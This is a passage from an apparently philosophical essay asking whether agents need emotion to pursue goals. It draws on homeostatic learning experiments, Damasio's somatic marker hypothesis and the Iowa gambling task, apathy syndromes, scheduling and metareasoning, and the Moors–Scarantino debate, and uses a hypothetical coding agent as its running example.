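Researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Damasio ask whose goals these are, and argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have its own overarching goal of self-preservation. Living things have this goal because they depend on homeostasis, the regulation of the body's internal state within limits that keep it alive. Man and Damasio see feelings as the mental expression of how that regulation is going. A machine that had to maintain itself might therefore acquire a source of motivation and some equivalent of feeling.

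The neuropsychologist Mark Solms (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, also treats affect as an extended form of homeostasis, and locates it in the upper brainstem. His main interest is consciousness, but his account of what affect does doesn't depend on his claims about consciousness. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of animals in a burning building. Their automatic breathing no longer keeps their blood gases in balance, and natural selection has given them no reflex for the situation. An animal that registers rising carbon dioxide as bad can tell whether its movements are helping while there is still time to try others. This signal is similar to Carver and Scheier's progress signal, and it tracks a need the animal didn't choose.

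An animal has several needs and can act on only a few at once. Solms and colleagues think affect ranks these needs by both their size and the opportunity to meet them. A full bladder may go unnoticed through a long lecture and become pressing when the lecture ends. In a podcast interview (PRISM, *Mark Solms*, 2025), Solms says a machine would require several conflicting needs of this kind because a single reward would not be enough.

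An animal can't choose safely by adding its needs together, because a single unmet need can kill it. Suppose each need runs from 0 to 10, and 10 is fatal. One way out of a burning building leaves an animal at 2 for heat and 10 for suffocation, and another leaves it at 7 for both. The totals are 12 and 14, so an animal that minimised the total would take the first route and die. Beaudoin and Sloman had a similar worry about putting every goal on one scale.

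This is a good argument against simple addition, but it doesn't show that an agent needs feeling. A planner that throws out any route with a 10 in it, then compares the rest, would also survive. Solms and colleagues concede in a footnote that their agent must eventually use a single number to choose between plans. The number is "expected free energy", roughly how badly the agent expects its predictions and preferences to fail under a given plan. They require the agent to keep its needs separate while calculating this number.

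Their simulated agent has three competing needs. It repeatedly infers which need matters most, given its other needs and what is available nearby. It then picks a plan to meet that need and revises the plan when events don't match its expectations, while fixed routines handle the other two. This is a much better candidate for a functional emotion than an alarm on a disk, because the same inference shapes both what the agent attends to and what it does.

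The test that Solms and colleagues discuss, however, is meant to show whether such an agent feels anything. Zebrafish will return to a place where they received a drug with no nutritional value. Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would likewise return to a place with signals that used to mean a need was about to be met. They haven't reported running the experiment, and it wouldn't show that affect helps, because by their own account an agent with no felt uncertainty would detect the missing nutrition and stop going. They answer that real agents can't have such good information about themselves, since the human brain has about 10 million sensory neurons to track some 30 trillion cells. That is a reason for an agent to keep track of uncertainty, but many programs already do this, and it doesn't show that the uncertainty has to be felt.

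They also contrast their agent, whose mistakes can end its existence, with a language model, which has no stake in its own survival and loses nothing by giving a false answer. But it isn't clear why survival should be the only kind of goal that counts. A coding agent that really needed electricity would have a reason to protect its power supply, but no reason to care about refunds until someone connected refunds to electricity. Anyone who could do that could presumably have given it the goal of finishing the refunds directly.

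### Pessoa's objection to an emotion module

Luiz Pessoa, who gave the earlier example of a desert breakdown in which emotion supplies urgency, would think most of these designs give emotion too small a role. MindBlog's *Do intelligent robots need emotion?* (2017) reprints parts of an essay in which he criticises engineers for adding emotion as a module that adjusts a few other parts. He wants emotion and motivation to influence every component of the architecture, and every component to influence them, so that all of an agent's computations reflect the significance of what it perceives or plans. He regards it as settled that robots need emotion.

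Conscious Entities discusses another of Pessoa's examples, robots on Mars that must plan alternative routes and choose between priorities, and questions why this would require emotion. A route planner that counts the battery use of every step already has value built into each computation. If that is enough for Pessoa, he is defending the trivial version of the claim. Otherwise, he needs to say what the planner can't do. The human brain may well mix emotion and cognition as thoroughly as he says, but it is only one working design, and others may not need to do the same.

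### What the homeostatic systems did

Some researchers have built learners with needs. *Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) describes a small network that classifies handwritten digits and can "ingest" them to change its learning rate, which sets how much the network changes after each example. Ingesting a digit from 0 to 4 lowers the rate, and ingesting one from 5 to 9 raises it. Every hundred images, the network classifies the current digit and simulates retraining on recent images at the old rate and at the new one. It ingests the digit if the new rate gives better accuracy and rejects it otherwise.

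The researchers then repeatedly swapped the labels of two random digits, so that every zero might count as a nine. With no swaps, a network with a constant learning rate did best, and the homeostatic one was only slightly worse up to about 10 swaps per pass through the data. At 500 swaps per pass, or one every hundred images, the constant network fell almost to chance while the homeostatic one kept improving. The homeostatic network also tended to keep its high learning rate after swaps became less frequent, which may have hurt its performance in those periods.

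Man and colleagues attribute the benefit to the network's vulnerability to its own mistakes, but their experiment doesn't isolate that cause. They compared the network with one whose learning rate stayed constant and one whose rate varied at random, and neither could test a new rate before adopting it. The obvious control is a network that runs the same simulation but can raise or lower its rate at any time. If it did equally well, the benefit would come from testing rates in advance. In the paper's pseudocode, the rate moves in the direction the network predicted even when the network misreads the digit, so a misreading never causes the unexpected harm that the analogy with eating suggests. They also didn't compare their method with Adam, a standard way of adjusting the size of learning steps, and their network classifies images without acting on a world.

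In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) built an agent, the Possessor, that has food. At each step it can eat or pass food to a Partner that can do nothing for itself. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step unless the agent gets food. The Possessor's "drive" is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.0 when it is low, and its reward is proportional to the fall in drive.

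Suppose the Possessor has high energy and the Partner has low energy. With the reward scale set to 1, eating changes nothing and earns 0. Passing the food carries a 10% risk of losing 2.94, for an expected reward of −0.29. An agent whose reward depends only on its own energy should therefore eat. Yoshida and Man let a second version of the agent observe the Partner's energy, but it still hardly ever shared. In a third version, they added half the Partner's drive to the Possessor's own. Feeding the Partner then adds 1.47 to the reward, which raises the expected reward for passing to about 1.18. The trained agent shared often enough to keep both alive for long periods.

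The result seems to fit Hume's view of motivation, since information about the Partner's hunger made no difference until it entered the Possessor's drive. But it is a weak test of that view, because the arithmetic settles the answer before training starts. In the third version, the network never receives the Partner's energy as an input. The drive shaped its habits during training, and in the test it frequently passes food without any information about whether the Partner needs it. So something that works like affect can teach an agent what to pursue without directly guiding its behavior afterward.

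Man and colleagues acknowledge the danger in the wider programme, writing "Robots optimized for self-preservation — what could possibly go wrong?", and suggest adding empathy. Yoshida and Man's results support the idea that empathy has to change what an agent wants, not just give it information about others.

### Damasio's patient Elliot

Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis describes how feelings help people choose between options. As *Unconscious knowledge* explains it, the brain associates situations with the bodily changes that accompanied them. For example, if someone feels sick after losing money on a risky investment, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, stores the connection. A similar offer later gives the person a bad feeling, either because the body reacts again or because the brain produces an "as-if" version of the reaction without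 involving the body. The feeling lets the person drop a bad option before working through all its consequences.

In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio described a pathe called Elliot, who had been a successful professional until surgeons removed a brain tumour along with damaged frontal tissue. Elliot's intelligence and memory still tested as normal or better, but at work he could spend an entire afternoon deciding how to sort a set of documents. He lost his job, bad investments bankrupted him, and his marriage ended. He reported that subjects that had once moved him strongly no longer did. In the laboratory, he could think of plenty of reasonable solutions to a social problem, but said he still wouldn't know what to do.

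Damasio's patient Elliot could spend an afternoon deciding how to sort documents. Simon's rule of accepting a good enough result should prevent this failure to stop. Damasio thinks feeling normally prevents it by making some options unattractive early on. Sloman objects that feeling and deciding may both depend on a shared mechanism. Elliot's case doesn't answer this objection, because he lost his feelings and his ability to decide at the same time.

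Engineers have nevertheless used the hypothesis. Cominelli, Mazzei and De Rossi (2018), in *SEAI*, based a humanoid robot's control system on Damasio's theory. They wanted the robot to behave more like a person in social settings, not to find out whether a robot could pursue goals without somatic markers.

### The Iowa gambling task

To test the hypothesis on more people, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues introduced a card game in 1994. Players draw 100 cards from four decks and try to make as much money as they can. They don't know the payoffs, which *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* sets out:

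| Deck | Gain on every card | Losses in ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D, while patients with ventromedial damage continued to prefer the bad decks, A and B. In 1997 Bechara's team also measured the slight sweating of players' skin before each choice and regularly asked them what they thought was going on. Healthy players began to sweat more before drawing from the bad decks, and to avoid those decks, before they could explain why. Some of the patients could eventually explain which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

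Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged the first of these findings in 2004. They questioned players in more detail and found that those who chose well could usually already report which decks were better. If so, ordinary knowledge could guide their choices, leaving less for an unconscious bodily signal to explain. *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge* supported their conclusion, and found that players' learning didn't follow differences in their bodily responses to the decks.

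Barnaby Dunn, Tim Dalgleish and Andrew Lawrence raised other doubts in a 2006 review of the evidence. Sweating before a risky draw might reflect the size of the possible win or loss instead of a judgement that the deck is bad. The patients might also have trouble with something more specific than emotion, such as unlearning a preference. That is quite plausible given the order of the cards, because deck B pays $100 eight times in a row before its $1,250 loss on the ninth card, so a sensible player starts by liking it. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah had tested this in 2005 by rearranging the cards so that the bad decks' losses came early. Ventromedial patients then did about as well as healthy players.

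Deck B causes another problem because it wins on nine cards out of ten, so someone who pays attention to how often they win, rather than how much, will like it. *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* treats win frequency as a separate influence on choice. Healthy players also vary a good deal in how they play, which makes it harder to treat a patient's preference for a bad deck as a symptom.

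*Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* collects replies from Damasio's defenders. They say that other data, including brain imaging and drug studies, support the hypothesis. They also say that critics have misread it, since a somatic marker doesn't have to be unconscious and is supposed to assist reasoning. That's fair, but it makes the card game less useful to them. If conscious knowledge and markers work together, good choices by players who know the payoffs don't show which one guided them. The most suggestive evidence is still the patients who could name the bad decks but kept drawing from them, and after Fellows and Farah's work, a persistent early preference explains their choices about as well as missing emotion does.

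### People who respond but rarely begin

Elliot had trouble choosing, but he started plenty of things. Other patients start almost nothing. In 1984 the neurologist Dominique Laplane and colleagues described three people who had recovered from toxic damage to the brain with normal intellectual abilities and little or no difficulty in moving. Left alone, they did very little, and when someone prompted them they became active again. All had damage on both sides of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to start and select actions. Neurologists now call the condition auto-activation deficit. As *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* describes it, patients may stay in the same place all day without speaking or taking any initiative, and outside stimulation reverses this only partly and for a while. (The resemblance to an AI that waits for questions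 is hard to miss.)

If affect supplies initiative, people with auto-activation deficit, who lack initiative, should have lost their affect too. In 1988, Michel Habib and Michel Poncet described similar patients as having lost interest and feeling along with their drive, and named the syndrome athymhormia, from Greek words for mood and impulse. Later evidence makes this look too simple. In *Disconnecting force from money*, Liane Schmidt and colleagues (2008) asked 13 patients with auto-activation deficit to squeeze a grip. When told how hard to squeeze, the patients adjusted their force about as well as 13 people with Parkinson's disease. When the amount of money they could win depended on their force, they squeezed no harder for large sums than for small ones, unlike the people with Parkinson's. Yet the money affected how much people's skin sweated similarly in both groups.

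The patients' bodies apparently registered that more money was at stake, but the patients didn't try any harder. They seem to have lost the connection between valuing a reward and acting for it. *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* reports a similar interpretation by Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois, in which emotional processing continues but no longer amplifies the signal that selects a thought or action. If that's right, an emotional response isn't enough to produce initiative. These cases don't show whether it is necessary.

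It's often impossible to tell from behaviour alone whether someone has stopped valuing things or still values them but can't turn that into action. In one study of exploration, researchers furnished a room with each participant's favourite food, drinks, reading and music. People with the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia, a disease that often causes apathy, still showed little interest in exploring it. Either problem could explain this result.

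Damage elsewhere in the brain produces nearly the reverse of Laplane's cases. Solms points to animals that lose their cerebral cortex and still behave in coherent, goal-oriented ways, and to children born without most of theirs. Some of the children prefer particular toys and tunes, and a few learn to switch on a favourite toy, with signs of pleasure when it works. Their intellectual abilities are extremely limited, but they take initiative. This fits a theory in which motivation comes from older structures beneath the cortex, but it also fits the explanation that those structures start and select actions with or without help from emotion.

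### Dopamine and the cost of effort

Dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, seems to affect how much effort an animal will spend. In experiments by John Salamone and colleagues, rats could press a lever many times for food they liked or eat ordinary chow that was freely available. Normal rats mostly pressed the lever. Rats with reduced dopamine activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the basal ganglia, switched to the chow. They still ate, so they hadn't lost their appetite, but they were less willing to work for better food.

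Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine-producing cells, may affect movement in a similar way. *Brain mechanisms underlying automatic and unconscious control of motor action* describes a proposal by Pietro Mazzoni and colleagues that patients move slowly because losing dopamine makes the effort of moving fast count for more relative to its benefit. Some patients who can barely move will suddenly run in an emergency, so they must still be able to move fast.

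A program without emotions can become apathetic in this way. The coding agent's imaginary scheduler scored the refund module at 2.7 and the failing test at 0.75. If it also skipped anything that scored below 0.5, and every token counted six times as much, the scores would fall to 0.45 and about 0.13, and the agent would stop working. Its goals and its estimates of value and success would be the same, but from outside it would look as if it no longer cared. A large enough reward for the refunds, the equivalent of a fire in the building, would get it working again.

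This doesn't mean that apathy in people depends on only one number. Perhaps the brain uses affect to set how heavily effort counts against acting, in which case the distinction wouldn't help anyone who wanted to leave affect out. But studying the patients can't establish this, because the damage that removes their initiative also affects how they select actions. *Should I stay or should I go?* describes the pre-supplementary motor area, a region towards the back of the frontal lobe, as a gate through which possible actions become actual ones. *Neural basis of self-initiative in relation to apathy in a student sample* reports a study of healthy students, who did a task with no rewards and no calculation of effort. Giving them more freedom to choose what to do and when still activated regions involved in attention, executive control and decision-making.

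Evidence from strokes is harder to interpret. *Neuroanatomy of post-stroke depression* links patients' loss of motivation to damage in several frontal areas as well as the basal ganglia. In *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome*, De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues (2008) describe a patient with an auto-activation deficit, poor planning and control, and false memories. The deficit is more isolated in cases like Laplane's, and in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019) describe someone whose cognition and motivation recovered separately. So a person can lose initiative while keeping most of their intellect, but none of these cases isolates lost emotion as the cause.

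Elliot comes closest to having goals without emotion. After his feelings faded, he still went into business and invested his savings. He wanted things, or at least behaved as if he did, but he had trouble choosing among them and knowing when to stop. However, his emotions had weakened without disappearing, so someone who thinks goals depend on feeling can reply that he had enough left to get started.

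## Setting priorities without emotion

Elliot's afternoon with the documents was a failure of scheduling, a problem computer scientists have worked on for decades without mentioning emotion. The strongest case against the theories so far is that ordinary methods already do the jobs the theories assign to emotion: interrupting a task for something urgent, ranking goals, and deciding when to persist and when to give up. This case doesn't depend on how brains work, because if even one system can do these jobs without emotion, then emotion isn't necessary for them.

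### Interrupts and deadlines

When data arrives from the internet, a computer's network card sends the processor a signal. The processor saves its place, runs a short program to handle the data, and goes back to what it was doing. These signals have priorities, so an urgent one can interrupt the response to a less urgent one. The operating system can also block most of them during work that shouldn't be interrupted, much as Beaudoin and Sloman's attention filter holds back a goal that isn't insistent enough.

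Scheduling by deadline is even simpler, since the system always runs the task whose deadline is nearest. In 1973 the computer scientists Chung Laung Liu and James Layland studied tasks that recur at fixed intervals and can interrupt one another, each due before its next turn. They proved that on one processor this rule meets every deadline as long as the tasks together need no more than 100% of the processor's time. For example, a task that takes one hour in every two and another that takes two hours in every five need 90% of the time between them, so neither will be late. This is a big improvement on a plain queue, which Simon thought worked only when goals needed a small fraction of the time available. But the rule does badly when there is too much to do, because it ignores which tasks matter most.

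The disk that fills during a long job hardly needs an alarm if it fills predictably, because a scheduler can start cleaning before hour 3.5. Watching for the 90% mark then adds overhead without any benefit. Interrupts are worth the overhead when events differ from the planner's predictions, and even then they can be ordinary hardware interrupts, like those a network card sends.

### How often to reconsider a plan

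An agent can also waste time by rethinking what it has already decided. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that people with limited time need intentions as well as beliefs and desires, because an intention settles a question and rules out options that conflict with it. Engineers turned this idea into a software design called the belief-desire-intention agent. Rao and Georgeff (1995) explain that beliefs represent the agent's information, desires represent its motivation, and intentions represent the results of its deliberation. A "desire" here is a stored description of an outcome, and nothing in the design has to resemble an emotion.

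David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested how firmly such an agent should stick to its intentions. In their 1991 experiments, holes appeared and disappeared on a simulated grid, and the agent scored by reaching a hole before it disappeared. "Bold" agents carried out their whole plan before making another, while "cautious" agents reconsidered after every step. Bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, because cautious ones spent their time planning instead of moving. When it changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better, because they dropped plans that could no longer succeed and noticed new opportunities.

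Suppose, for example, that planning takes 2 units of time, each step takes 1, and the nearest hole is ten steps away. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 12 units. The cautious agent plans before each step and needs 30, so if the hole lasts for 20 units, only the bold agent scores. If the hole disappears after 4 units, the bold agent keeps walking to the now-empty square, while the cautious one turns round the next time it plans.

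Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that reconsidered their plans only after particular events, such as the disappearance of the hole they were heading for. These events act like Simon's interrupt, except that they interrupt a commitment rather than a calculation.

So how long an agent should persist depends on how fast the world changes and how long replanning takes, and a program can measure both. But the experimenters fixed each agent's boldness in advance. In a world that is calm for an hour and then chaotic, an agent would have to adjust its own boldness, perhaps by keeping a running estimate of how often unexpected events have occurred recently. An estimate that rose after a few such events and kept the agent cautious for some time afterwards would begin to resemble a mood.

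### What a thought is worth

Overload was the weak point of scheduling by deadline. When an agent can't do everything, or think about everything, it needs some measure of what is worth the effort. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald supplied one around 1990 in their work on metareasoning, which is reasoning about which computation to do next and when to stop. They gave each possible computation a value:

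value of a computation = expected utility of the action chosen after it − expected utility of the action the agent would choose now − cost of computing

The agent runs the computation with the highest value and acts when none has a value above zero.

Suppose the coding agent can release the new payment code or hold it back. Releasing it is worth 10 if the failing test is out of date, which has a 70% chance, and −20 if the bug is real. Holding it back is worth 0. Releasing now has an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1, so the agent would release it. If the agent investigates first, it will release the code only if the test is out of date, for an expected value of 7. Investigating therefore gains 6, and if it uses tokens worth 2, its net value is 4. If the agent were already 99% sure that the test was out of date, investigating would gain only 0.2 and wouldn't be worth the tokens. Investigating would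 gain nothing if the agent was going to hold the code back whatever it found.

This also gives a basis for the limit on effort that Simon left open. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) proved that the expected number of computations under the best policy is no more than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the example, perfect information is worth 6, so if each attempt costs 0.5, the best policy makes at most 12 attempts on average. The paper also showed that an agent using the common shortcut of checking only whether one more computation would be worth its cost tends to stop too early, because it often takes several computations to change a decision. An agent that gives up on the test after two attempts might be making this mistake.

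The same arithmetic applies to watching for trouble. Suppose each step carries a 2% chance of an event that loses the agent 100 points if it goes unnoticed. A check that always catches the event in time saves 2 points on average, so checking at every step is worthwhile if each check uses less than 2 points. If the check works only half the time, the limit falls to 1 point. If a check uses 5 points but the agent can undo the damage for up to four steps, it should check every fourth step. The chance of at least one event in four steps is about 7.8%, so each check saves about 7.8 points. The agent can work out how vigilant to be this way, although nothing in the calculation corresponds to being worried.

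Another result from Hay and colleagues is a problem for simple ways of setting priorities. An agent must choose between three options. A is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, B is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and C is a fallback whose value the agent knows. Examining A or B subtracts 0.2 from the result. If C is worth 0, the agent should examine A first, for an expected result of 1.05 compared with 1.01 for starting with B. If C is worth 1, it should start with B, for 1.20 compared with 1.14. A program that scores each option separately, like the one that divides value by cost, would use the same order in both cases, because A and B are unchanged, and would be wrong in one of them. A feeling attached separately to each option would fail in the same way, so this result is not an argument for emotion.

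### Moors's reversal

These methods show that a machine could set priorities without emotion. The psychologist Agnes Moors thinks that people mostly do so too. In *The Integrated Theory of Emotional Behavior Follows a Radically Goal-directed Approach*, she contrasts two processes that produce behaviour. A stimulus-driven process links features of a situation to a response, so that danger produces a tendency to flee. A goal-directed process compares the expected utility of the available actions. Many theories of emotion treat the stimulus-driven process as the default and deliberation as a way to regulate it. Moors proposes that the two processes run in parallel and that the goal-directed one usually controls behaviour.

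Her goal-directed process is a cycle that begins when a person detects a mismatch between the situation and a goal, such as an insult from a colleague and the goal of being respected at work. The mismatch produces a second goal, to reduce it, which the person can pursue in three ways. They can act, by shouting or making a joke, change the goal and stop caring about respect at work, or reinterpret the event, perhaps deciding that the insult was a desperate bid for attention. The process selects the option with the highest expected utility, and the outcome starts the next cycle. The coding agent can similarly respond to its failing test by fixing the fault, settling for a smaller migration, or concluding that the test is out of date.

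Moors argues that this explains cases where a fixed link between situation and response would produce the wrong behaviour. People flee from a venomous snake, but fleeing from one behind glass in a zoo would waste energy. An alarming sound may come from a tiger, or from a train that the person is about to miss and should run towards. Defenders of fixed links can say that danger produces only a general tendency to seek safety. Moors replies that this leaves almost everything unexplained, because something still has to determine whether the person runs, fights or hides.

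In *Emotions as High-Impact Decisions* (2026), Moors extends the account to most behaviour and feelings, whether or not people call them emotional, and attributes them to many such cycles, which are arranged in hierarchies and compete with one another. People call an episode emotional when a lot is at stake. But stakes are a matter of degree, and she sees no point where a different mechanism takes over. She concludes that "emotion" isn't a useful scientific category.

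If she is right, emotion depends on goals, not the other way around. The cycle can't start without a goal for the situation to clash with, so a system without goals couldn't have anything that people would call an emotional episode. This is good evidence against the idea that a special emotional mechanism chooses between goals or keeps people at them. It is weaker evidence against Hume, because the cycle presupposes a first goal, as Simon's interrupt did.

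In *Demystifying the role of emotion in behaviour* (2018), Moors and Maja Fischer acknowledge that some theories define utility in terms of pleasure and pain, while others try to define it without reference to feeling. On the first kind of definition, the calculation that was supposed to replace emotion already includes affect. In *On Valence*, Peter Carruthers describes a growing view that valence is the common currency of all intuitive decisions, in people and other animals. He thinks valence represents how good or bad something is for the creature. That could be true of animals without being true of the coding agent, which can read its utilities from a table.

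### Paralysis and stubborn fear

The philosopher Andrea Scarantino replied in *Moors' Eliminativism Cross-Examined* (2026) that emotional behaviour differs in important ways from behaviour that follows from weighing costs and benefits. He had already proposed a rival account in *The Motivational Theory of Emotions*, because he thought the leading philosophical theories hadn't explained how emotions move people to act. In his view, an emotion takes priority in the control of action and directs it toward a built-in goal, such as safety in the case of fear. He allows a lot of flexibility in what triggers the emotion and how the person pursues the goal, but he insists that a stimulus-driven process gives the goal priority without first comparing it with the alternatives.

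One of his two challenges to Moors is that emotion can paralyse decisions. A person can be so frightened that they do nothing, even when almost any option would be better. If people picked the action with the highest utility, they should choose one of those options instead. Moors could answer that two cycles with nearly equal utilities are blocking each other. Metareasoning offers another answer. Hay and colleagues describe a choice in which even the best policy has no fixed limit on how long it deliberates, because the evidence can keep returning to a balance. But they also show that the expected utility lost to deliberating is never more than perfect information would be worth, and a person who freezes in the path of a car loses more than that.

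Paralysis is an awkward example for both sides because Elliot's case suggests that too little emotion, as well as too much, can leave people unable to decide. Several different faults may cause this inability.

Scarantino's other challenge is recalcitrance, where an emotion survives a contrary belief. A passenger may sincerely believe that a plane is safe and still be terrified. If the expected utility of getting off depends on the chance of a crash, and the passenger thinks that chance is tiny, the urge to get off should disappear. Moors could reply that the beliefs and goals in her cycle are unconscious by default, so the passenger might sincerely say that the plane is safe while another part of the mind represents it as dangerous. The passenger might also have more than one goal. Stussi, Gaudré and Sander use her theory in this way in *Demystifying the Role of Goal-Related Processes* (2026),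 suggesting that people who compulsively read bad news may put reducing uncertainty above feeling good.

If a theory can invoke hidden goals or unconscious beliefs without independent evidence, it fits every possible observation. Moors suggests, for example, that addicts keep taking a drug they no longer enjoy because it still serves some other goal or has become a goal in itself. *Some Reflections on the Goal-Directed Theory of Emotion* (2025) accepts that emotional episodes involve decisions but concludes that explaining the irrationality of recalcitrant emotions requires two mechanisms. Two mechanisms also seem the more natural explanation of the frightened passenger. Moors already allows that stimulus-driven processes sometimes determine behavior, so the dispute is partly about how often they do. In the subtitle of *Author Reply* (2026), her answer to Scarantino and the other critics,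 she claims only that goal-directed cycles "still explain most phenomena called emotions".

Élisabeth Pacherie, also a philosopher, gives a different reply in *Kinds of Goal-Directed Processes and Kinds of Values* (2026). She distinguishes two types of goal-directed process, asks what sense of "value" applies to emotional goals, and on that basis re-examines whether Moors's conclusion is unavoidable. Moors infers that emotional behaviour has no mechanism of its own because it is goal-directed, but this doesn't follow if there is more than one type of goal-directed process. For example (the example isn't Pacherie's), a woman at home might weigh leaving the house against finishing a letter. If the house is on fire, she stops comparing goals and looks only for a way out. She is pursuing a goal in both cases, but in the fire she doesn't weigh escape against anything else. Whether a difference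 like that should be called "emotion" depends on how differently the two processes work internally.

Both replies are about people, so a further step is needed to get from them to the claim that an agent needs emotion. Paralysis and fear of flying are evidence that people have a process that can override their considered judgement, but in both cases that process does harm. These cases alone would give an engineer a reason to leave the process out.

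### Is the calculation too expensive?

The obvious reason to keep something like emotion is that weighing everything takes too long. Russell and Subramanian (1995) argue that because choosing an action requires computation, and computation takes time, perfectly rational agents don't exist in nontrivial environments. Metareasoning was meant to help by directing the computation, but it requires computation too. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) points out that an agent must then divide its time between planning and thinking about planning, which is another problem of the same kind, and so on without end.

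*Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* shows how hard it can be to divide limited thinking time between several actions before choosing one. Even when evaluating each action is extremely simple, the problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly as the number of actions grows. Another problem in the paper, choosing a few observations to work out what state the world is in, is PSPACE-hard in general, which is thought to be harder still.

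A defender of emotion can use these results to argue that an agent without enough computation to work out what deserves attention needs a simple signal that is roughly right, and that affect may be that signal. *Metareasoning constraints couple narratives, affect and cognition* (2025) makes this argument. An agent can evaluate only a few of its options, so it has to pick which ones to evaluate, and a particular affective state reduces the computation needed to pick them. The paper adds that such a heuristic is probably useful in high-stakes situations that recur and leave little time to think.

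The hardness results rule out exact answers in general, but they give little guidance on which approximation to use. The monitoring rule takes one multiplication. A bold agent avoids most of the computation by not asking the question. The regress also ends if a designer fixes the top-level rule for dividing time beforehand, or if the agent learns it from practice. *Learning to select computations* (2017) takes the second approach, treating each computation as an action that uses resources and learning which ones to take. Most of the work happens in training, so the agent needs little computation to use what it has learned.

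The main limitation of the alternatives that use little compute is that each adjusts only one thing. When the payment test fails, the coding agent might need to reset five: how widely it searches, how many tests it runs, how large its edits are, what it retrieves from memory, and how readily it asks a person. Suppose working out each setting separately takes 2,000 tokens, or 10,000 in all. A single estimate of how dangerous the situation is also takes 2,000, and all five processes can use it. The shared estimate saves 8,000 tokens, so it is the better choice if the slightly wrong settings it produces do less harm than that saving is worth. The agent saves far more if it also keeps the estimate for ten steps instead of recalculating it every time.

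A broad signal is useful when one cause calls for many changes. A bug that charges customers twice is a reason for caution nearly everywhere, but an agent that reacted to a broken link in the documentation by rereading all the payment code would waste its budget. Keeping the estimate for ten steps has the drawback that Kinny and Georgeff found in bold agents, because the danger may be over by the third. Within those limits, the argument is good, and it is the best support for the practical reading. An agent that is short of time in a world whose dangers affect many of its activities has good reason to use a broad signal that takes little computation and lasts for a while.

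### When a signal is like an emotion

Plenty of ordinary machines have such a signal. When a phone's battery runs low, low-power mode dims the screen, stops apps from refreshing in the background and checks for mail less often. On some phones it stays on until the battery is well above the level that triggered it. One cheap measurement has a broad and lasting effect, and hardly anyone would say that the phone is anxious. Four features, taken together, would bring a signal much closer to an emotion:

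- Valence: the signal marks the situation as good or bad for the system, and the system learns to seek or avoid whatever led to it. A scheduler's priority number says only how soon to do something, and an opportunity can be as urgent as a threat.
- Control over several processes at once: the signal changes what the system notices, remembers and risks. A scheduler changes the order of work.
- Persistence: the state outlasts its trigger and fades at its own rate. A scheduler recalculates, and yesterday's emergency has no effect on today's order.
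- Resistance to deliberate override: the state continues for a time after the system has concluded that there is nothing to worry about. A scheduler drops a task as soon as someone corrects its entry.

Low-power mode has the second feature and some of the third. It lacks valence, because the phone doesn't learn to avoid the app that drained its battery. It also lacks resistance, since the owner can turn the mode off with a tap. The frightened passenger has all four features. These features come in degrees and a system can have any mixture of them, so there will often be no clear answer to whether a signal "is" an emotion. Experiments can test whether language models have states with these features.

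Resistance to override can be useful, though it looks like a pure defect in the passenger. An agent's reasoning can be wrong, and other people can manipulate it. If a user could persuade the coding agent that charging real customers is a harmless way to test the payment code, it would help to have some part of the system that the argument couldn't change. Engineers already build this kind of resistance into machines such as industrial presses, where a safety interlock keeps the press from closing while its guard is open, whatever the operator believes about where their hands are. The interlock resists override completely and has none of the other three features.

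A designer can therefore get each benefit from a separate part. The coding agent could have a cautious mode that affects all its work and ends when the agent establishes that the test was out of date, and a fixed lock on charging real cards. It would be careful when it should be, nobody could talk it into charging real cards, and it would stop rereading payment code once the danger had passed. A single state with all four features might be easier to build or to learn, and it might cope better with dangers that nobody thought to add a lock for. To show that an agent needs the combined state, defenders of that view would have to find tasks where the combined state does better than the separate parts with the same resources.

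## What turned language models into agents

Within about five years, language models went from finishing sentences to working unattended for hours. Developers know what they changed at each step, so this history is a useful test of the theories. If pursuing goals requires something like emotion, models should have begun to act as agents when they acquired it. Simon's theory predicts that a system needs interrupts once it has several goals with deadlines it can't foresee. Carver and Scheier's predicts that persistence depends on a measure of progress, and Hume's argument requires only some end to pursue. None of the three specifies a level of capability at which a system starts to act, and the history suggests that no such level exists.

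### From predicting text to following requests

A language model is first trained to predict text. During this pretraining, software adjusts the model to give a higher probability to each token that comes next in an enormous amount of text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token, so a probability of 0.5 results in a penalty of 0.69, and 0.9 results in 0.11. The penalty doesn't depend on anything that happens in the world after the prediction.

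A model at this stage can describe the pursuit of goals very well. If a burglar in a story finds the door locked, the model will probably have the burglar try a window. If the next story is about someone who gives up easily, it will just as readily have that person give up. The goal belongs to the character and lasts only as long as the text. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, sometimes responded to a request by writing more requests, because requests often come in lists.

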